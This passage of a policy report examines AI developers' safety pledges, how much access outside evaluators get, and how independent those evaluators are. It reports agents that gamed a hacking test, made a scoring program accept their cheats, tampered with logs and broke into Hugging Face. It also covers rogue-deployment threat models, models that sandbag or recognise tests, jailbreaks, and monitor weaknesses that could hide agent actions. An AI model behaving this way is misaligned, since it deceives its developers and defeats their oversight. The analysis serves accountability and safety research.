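California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, so the law could not have shortened the time before Anthropic noticed its break-ins. The law also defines these incidents narrowly. For example, it covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but it might not cover a break-in that harms only computers.

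### Dishonesty, mistakes and competition

A company can fail to keep a promise because it never meant to, because it tried and made mistakes, or because keeping it would have let competitors win. The right response depends on which of these happened. Fining a company for lying does not fix badly designed tests. If a company already knows the risk but feels it has to continue anyway, better tests will not stop it.

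Evidence of outright dishonesty is fairly weak. OpenAI's computing pledge is the most suspicious case, because the company could have kept it without anyone's cooperation. Even there, the published evidence is mainly complaints from people who had left the company or spoke anonymously. The best remedy would be to make promises specific enough to check and to require companies to publish the figures, so that a company planning to break its word would have to lie about something measurable.

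Mistakes explain most of the incidents better than bad faith does. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any reason to want its models to attack strangers, and a sincere company could have run the same faulty tests. The remedy is for someone outside the team to check that a test is isolated before it starts, and for companies to share what went wrong afterwards. Large automatic fines for every reported incident could discourage developers from searching their records for past ones.

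Competition is the most convincing explanation for the weaker safety frameworks. Four rival companies changed their pledges in the same direction, and Anthropic said that competition was the reason. Auditors who only check whether a company follows its own framework would not help much, since Anthropic could have passed such an audit both before and after February 2026. Only a rule that applies to all the competitors and that none of them can rewrite would remove the reason to weaken the frameworks.

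A company that never intended to stop would also blame its competitors. One way to test a company's sincerity is to look at how it responds to laws that would bind every developer. A developer that wants to be careful but fears being overtaken should welcome such a law, because its competitors would have to follow it too. Anthropic does reasonably well by this test, although its proposals would also burden its rivals. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, but that summer reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had found that the public messages of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their positions on legislation.

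Anthropic's own policy says that its safety recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all frontier developers and decided whose safety arguments were good enough. Karnofsky, who did more than anyone to remove the promise to pause, wrote in a post that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

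## What outside evaluators can find out

If AI companies should not be solely responsible for safety, outsiders need to see the evidence. The companies currently decide how much of it outsiders see, and the conclusions evaluators can support depend heavily on the kind of access they have.

### What each kind of access can prove

| Access | A claim an outsider could check | A claim that stays unchecked |
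|---|---|---|
| Public product | The chatbot refuses plain requests for help with a cyberattack | The company has no more dangerous model in internal use |
| Early model access | The new model fails at a particular attack even with its filters off | The version on sale will have the same safeguards as the one tested |
| Raw chain of thought | The model did not write down a plan to cheat on these tests | The model has no motive that it leaves unwritten |
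| Training records and code | Training did not reward cheating in a sample of tasks | Staff recorded every problem they noticed |
| Staff interviews | Managers heard the safety team's concerns before approving a release | Nothing went wrong that these employees didn't know about |
| Employee-level access | The company's risk report omits no serious concern that staff discussed | The model has no dangerous tendency that every existing test misses |

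OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Time is often the main constraint. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was due to have five business days with Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A team can run its existing tests in four days but has little time to write new ones for an unfamiliar model.

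A model's raw chain of thought helps explain its test results. If a model fails a hacking task, the failure alone doesn't show whether it lacked the skill or held back. An evaluator who can read its reasoning may find that the model guessed it was being tested and failed on purpose.

Internal documents let outsiders check a company's arguments as well as its models. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it could judge whether the public version hid anything important. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing.

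Even good records can leave out things that employees know. By the summer of 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The two counts may use different definitions, and the attorney general still has to prove his. But if he is even roughly right, outsiders had heard about only some of the incidents.

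### Flaws that developers had missed

Government testers with fairly modest access have found serious flaws. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new security holes the team found. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A real attacker could have controlled the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A team that examined only the model, or only the software around it, would probably have missed this attack.

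The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix through its own campaign with outside testers. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so it had only OpenAI's account that the released safeguards would hold. No scientific gap prevented this test. OpenAI could have given the institute the final version and waited for the result.

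METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, had deeper access and faced the same problem. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from each tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They worked on site with an escort and could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

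OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. METR had published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, which also found several new weaknesses. Both companies' own security teams had presumably been looking for weaknesses longer than the outside evaluators had.

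### Whether internal agents could go rogue

A hole in a monitoring system matters only if an agent might use it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside a frontier developer could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, and told METR how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

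METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. Agents have the means if they are capable of the harmful actions, a motive if they might attempt them, and an opportunity if an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three, so good monitoring can compensate for a model that sometimes misbehaves. Evaluators need different evidence for each. They can learn a lot about means by giving the model difficult tasks, but they can't judge opportunity without knowing how the company's security works.

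METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a company's serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July partly fits the warning, although OpenAI had started the agents involved as part of a test.

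The four companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could remove or anonymize confidential information about themselves, and METR noted only the removals it considered highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. A company could also leave without any announcement at any point before approving its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing what METR had found. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer or regulator can't use the report to see which one had the weakest safeguards. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

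### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

After an incident, investigators at least know that something went wrong and can ask why. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, tried to do this for the Hugging Face attack. They say in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI initially allowed two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, when many of the key events took place, but the published report gives its scope as June 26 to July 13.

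Their 91-page report explains much that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own servers. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the main findings. Within four hours, the agents worked out a universal way to cheat on their hacking test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An engineer who knew only that agents had broken into another company might have concluded that they wanted money or computing power and designed the wrong safeguards.

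The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in the six days, each of the three investigators would have had to get through about eight items a minute for eight hours a day. So they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote on X that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

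The report is better evidence of what happened than of what didn't, because a person can check the incriminating messages that an AI reader picked out but can't find the ones it missed without reading every message. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, so future investigators may have to work from records that the agents have altered. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security.

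Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Access was a bigger limit than redaction. In July METR had asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Investigators can form explanations from old messages, but to test them they need to run the models again, changing one condition at a time. If the agents stopped cooperating once someone repaired the scoring program, for example, the flaw would be a likely cause.

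### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR examined a different danger, the use of AI to speed up AI research. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic let it see data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores to compare how quickly the company's models had improved before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

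METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Access to unreleased models affected the answer. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer models that were not yet public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one large jump but no lasting change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that argument much harder to sustain. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the commentator who writes as thezvi.)

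Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is plausible, since any competitor would want to know what had doubled Anthropic's pace. But the redactions could also hide a mistake by METR or facts that would embarrass Anthropic, and readers cannot tell whether they do.

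Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR said it had seen no evidence of a significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times. A legislator deciding how urgently to act would care about this forecast more than almost anything else in the report, but cannot check the analysis behind it.

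### Why better access does not cure weak measurement

METR's estimate would have remained somewhat uncertain even with more documents. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into their answers, and employees feeling 12 times as productive does not mean the company progresses 12 times as fast.

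METR had trouble with a more established measure in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and warned that its figures were not robust. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the model tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The most capable models pass most of the tasks, which leaves few tasks near the crossing point.

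A simplified example shows how unstable this can be. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, and the longest tasks in the test take a person eight hours. The time horizon is then eight hours multiplied by the model's odds of success on those tasks:

| Successes on ten eight-hour tasks | Odds | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 to 3 | about 19 hours |
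| 8 | 8 to 2 | 32 hours |
| 9 | 9 to 1 | 72 hours |

Two more successes nearly quadruple the estimate. An evaluator who had the model's code and training records and worked alongside its designers would have the same problem. Solving it requires more long tasks, and someone has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes.

Tests of a model's intentions are even more difficult, because models increasingly recognize them. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. For example, if a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves in those it recognizes as tests, and recognizes 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehavior rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000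 would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Access can help evaluators a little when a model might behave differently under testing. The model's chain of thought may mention that it suspects a test, and records of its ordinary work inside the company show how it behaves when it isn't being tested. Neither method is reliable if the model writes down less of its reasoning or if the monitors miss things.

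The more independently a system works, the harder it is to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that going from a single model to a group of agents adds many new sources of variation to the results. Redwood's Alex Mallen said it is very hard to ensure that findings hold outside the test setting, but he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve some very long-term goal. Evaluations are therefore still useful, but a finding of "no sign of danger" is much weaker evidence than it sounds, however well the evaluator knows the company.

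### From employee-level access to approved staff

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators much of the access they lack. Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access".

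Negotiations over the details were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That fear has some basis, since METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time.

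Anthropic then gave outside evaluators more access. Under its October agreement with METR, employees may tell the six embedded researchers whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

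OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The nonprofit research lab Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

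The terms differ a good deal. This report takes the terms for the four OpenAI evaluators mainly from announcements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Duration | Access | Staff contact | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Internal tools like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Much as between colleagues | Narrow, predefined categories; METR can dispute them publicly | No veto by Anthropic |
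| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, team of six | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | People OpenAI has approved; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavorable | Two reports; limits on using what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | Not spelled out |
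| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chain of thought, selected tests and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not spelled out | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Not spelled out | Will publish findings as work proceeds |

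Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An approved list makes this harder, because the person who knows about an unexpected problem may not be on it.

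Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumor. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone left a bad test result out of a safety document. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo can't find the result, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits its conclusions, without telling the public what the engineer said.

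Transluce's publication rule may matter more. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will read only its findings about released models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public version could leave out important evidence, since in METR's work at Anthropic, including unreleased models made the acceleration larger and much harder to dispute.

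Still, the agreements let outsiders check things that tests of a finished model could not reveal. Apollo Research had already tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. Apollo will now assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection, because a record with no detected attempts is weak evidence if the monitors can't recognize subversive reasoning.

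The terms do not meet Altman's commitment, as Mowshowitz also concluded, although OpenAI invited the evaluators voluntarily. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but employees can talk to most of their colleagues without permission. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships, and it has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment for early 2027, with details still open.

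### AEF-1 and METR's October proposal

OpenAI defended its terms to NPR by saying that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. OpenAI is right that no law or industry-wide rule defines them, but it had at least two published yardsticks to work from.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions". It includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest, so that readers can see what limits an evaluator worked under. It also says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio's four days with Astra were a fifth of that, and people know this only because SecureBio filled in the disclosure. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its pilot at OpenAI, which suggests that the standard can cover embedded work too. Disclosure alone doesn't give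 an evaluator more time, and if evaluators wrote a stricter standard, companies might invite somebody else.

METR asked for considerably more in its October 14 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which divides the work into three assessments. The alignment assessment would analyze a developer's internal incidents and check whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems. The control assessment would examine whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected, and the third would measure how much AI is accelerating the developer's research. METR wants private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

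Anthropic's terms come fairly close to this standard, except that they exclude model architecture, while OpenAI's fall well short. In a footnote to its November announcement, OpenAI itself described METR's alignment assessment as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones.

Governments have also begun to write guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, aims to support outside evaluators by strengthening the science of testing. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Better science would help with problems like the unstable time horizon, but it would not give evaluators access to OpenAI's Slack. METR's proposal would provide that access, or something close to it. However, METR wrote it to describe how developers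 could work with METR, which can do this work only at companies that agree to let it in.

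## Whether evaluators can stay independent of the developers

An evaluator who works only at a developer's invitation has to consider whether they will be invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

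An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses and pays it, who controls what it sees and publishes, and where its staff used to work or hope to work next. It can be independent in some of these ways but not others. A university team with a government grant has no financial reason to please a developer, but the developer can still refuse it access. A consulting firm might have complete access and a contractual right to publish, yet keep quiet to protect other business with the same developer.

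### A field experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who came three times a year to sample waste water and chimney gases. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the results were unreliable, even though no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory,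 the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the samples.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
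- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the engineers found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

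| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the engineers found there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where someone other than the plant had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

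The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably had this effect because the owners of the dirtiest plants had more reason to expect punishment. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

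The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. Two years may also be too short for auditors and engineers to learn to collude. Still, the results persuaded Gujarat to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that officials could not influence who audited whom.

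### What would work for AI developers

Paying evaluators from a central fund would be the easiest feature to copy. The fee would have to cover thorough work, because evaluators who were paid too little would be tempted to take the same shortcuts that auditors took in Gujarat.

Random assignment would be harder. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organizations in the world evaluate AI, and many of them specialize. SecureBio, for example, could not take over an assessment of deception from Apollo Research. A lottery for that assessment might have only three entrants, but it could still help. If one of the three is lenient, a developer free to choose can hire it every time, whereas a lottery would pick it a third of the time. More importantly, no evaluator would win work by being lenient. Repeating the lottery every year would waste much effort, since a new team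 might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields with this problem.

The re-checks are the hardest feature to transfer. An engineer can measure the particles in chimney gas, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would deceive its developer. A second team could rerun the first team's tests and look for omissions in its report, but if the tests were bad, both teams would reach the same wrong answer.

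Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, failed. A body that accredits evaluators could use planted flaws like this to identify the competent ones, although success would only show that they could find the kinds of flaws someone had thought to plant.

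Re-checks would also need to cover a much larger share of AI assessments than of plant audits. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a re-check, a team with 15 plants would have about a 96% chance of facing at least one that year. At the same rate, an evaluator that carried out two large AI assessments a year would have a 36% chance.

Plants in Gujarat had a legal duty to submit an audit and could lose their water and electricity if they didn't. Even so, around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt. Most AI developers can decline an evaluator they dislike, so assigning evaluators by lottery would require a law that made developers admit whoever was drawn.

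### Enron, Boeing and Meta's Oversight Board

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case as a warning against financial dependence. The case also shows that the audit fee may not be the most important payment, because an auditor that wants to sell other services to a client has a reason to be lenient even if that fee is fixed.

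Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and created a board, funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, to inspect audit firms. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favor of it. Inspections have not made audits reliably good. In 2023, the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined, though they had chosen many of those audits because they looked risky.

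The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. At Boeing, these employees had a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation later published a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also withheld information about the aircraft's flight-control software from FAA officials, so better protection for these employees might not have prevented the crashes. In December 2020, Congress banned companies from interfering with the employees' certification work and required the FAA to approve the people who do it.

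METR pays its own staff, so its embedded evaluators are in a better position to stay independent than Boeing's certifiers, whom Boeing paid. But an evaluator who hopes to get a job at the developer is in a similar position to those certifiers, because the developer may soon decide her salary.

Meta tried to solve the payment problem when it set up its Oversight Board, which has reviewed decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram since 2020. The company put $130 million into a trust and could not take the money back, and it cannot dismiss members for rulings it dislikes. The board can overrule Meta on individual posts but can only advise it on general policy. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking program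 and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the changes as hasty but could not block them. Its members had secure funding, but Meta still controlled much of what they could see and which decisions they could make.

### METR's gifts and Accenture's other business

METR accepts no payment for assessing risks at AI companies. It relies on donations, including about $17 million, announced in 2024, from The Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. But developers give it free access to their models and the computing power to run them. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access and its work on unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies.

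METR's website lists 22 risk assessments since 2023. It carried out three without a company's involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR didn't need permission for these because the developers had published the weights. The other 19 depended on the developers' cooperation. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, METR worked without pay but let Anthropic review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide.

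METR also advises developers on writing their safety frameworks. If it later judges whether one of those frameworks is adequate, it may be judging its own advice. Financial auditors have long had rules against reviewing their own work, and METR could adopt similar rules by using different staff for the two jobs.

Accenture, a consulting company, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Since December 2025, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic that encourages companies to adopt Anthropic's products. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would also provide Anthropic's first embedded evaluators, who will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead them. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over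 five years. NPR noted that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its revenue. The evaluation fees alone are unlikely to make Accenture compliant. The joint business is a bigger concern, because a damning report on Claude could make Accenture's Claude-based services harder to sell. Andersen had the same kind of conflict at Enron.

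Anthropic argues for using Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI. Accenture may also work for other developers, and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. METR began its own embedded work at Anthropic in October, so a lenient report from either group could embarrass it if the other found something serious. Anthropic also accepts that the funding arrangement is unsatisfactory. It says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

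On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what independence requires, and the number of signatories later passed 200. They say that frontier developers should not own evaluators or take part in governing them, and that evaluators should not do other significant business with developers or accept any reward that depends on their findings. They also ask developers to give several evaluators the same access as their own safety staff and to leave the evaluators in full control of what they write.

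Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. METR meets all three conditions on paper, but free access to models can work like a reward that depends on its findings if a developer can cut off that access after a harsh report, even if no contract mentions this. The signatories included evaluators who may compete with Accenture for this work, so they had some interest in rules that would exclude it. That interest does not make the rules wrong, and they resemble those Congress imposed on accountants after Enron.

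### Friends, donors and shared assumptions

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that it shares a research center with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR says it has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs a person's skills against the risk of bias.

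Donors are another link between evaluators and developers. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic, and his philanthropic organization has funded Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Moskovitz has said he later moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit. A donor can influence a report without asking for a favorable one, because staff may know who funds them and what would upset that person.

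METR's record counts against simple favoritism. It publicly criticized Anthropic's February risk report, and it estimated that Anthropic's progress had accelerated more than Anthropic itself had estimated. But neither finding put the relationship at serious risk, so they don't show what METR would do if it found something that might make Anthropic end its cooperation.

These connections would be hard to avoid entirely. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means that "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they examine. A team with no ties to anyone in the industry might also be too inexperienced to notice a serious problem.

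Disclosure does less to address shared assumptions, because people rarely list their beliefs as conflicts of interest. Evaluators and developers who read the same essays and go to the same parties may all think superintelligence is near and a careful company should stay at the frontier. They may then treat continued development as settled and examine only how to do it safely. They could also exaggerate some dangers, such as a rogue AI, and neglect others, such as harm to users' mental health. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues recommend bringing in specialists in fields from privacy to physical safety. They also want audits to examine the incentives inside AI companies.

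Using several evaluators, as the open letter recommends, helps much more if they think differently. If two evaluators each miss 20% of serious problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. If they learned the same methods, and the second misses 80% of what the first missed, 16% will get past both. A developer could therefore learn less by hiring a third evaluator from the same circle than by hiring one very different critic.

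### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

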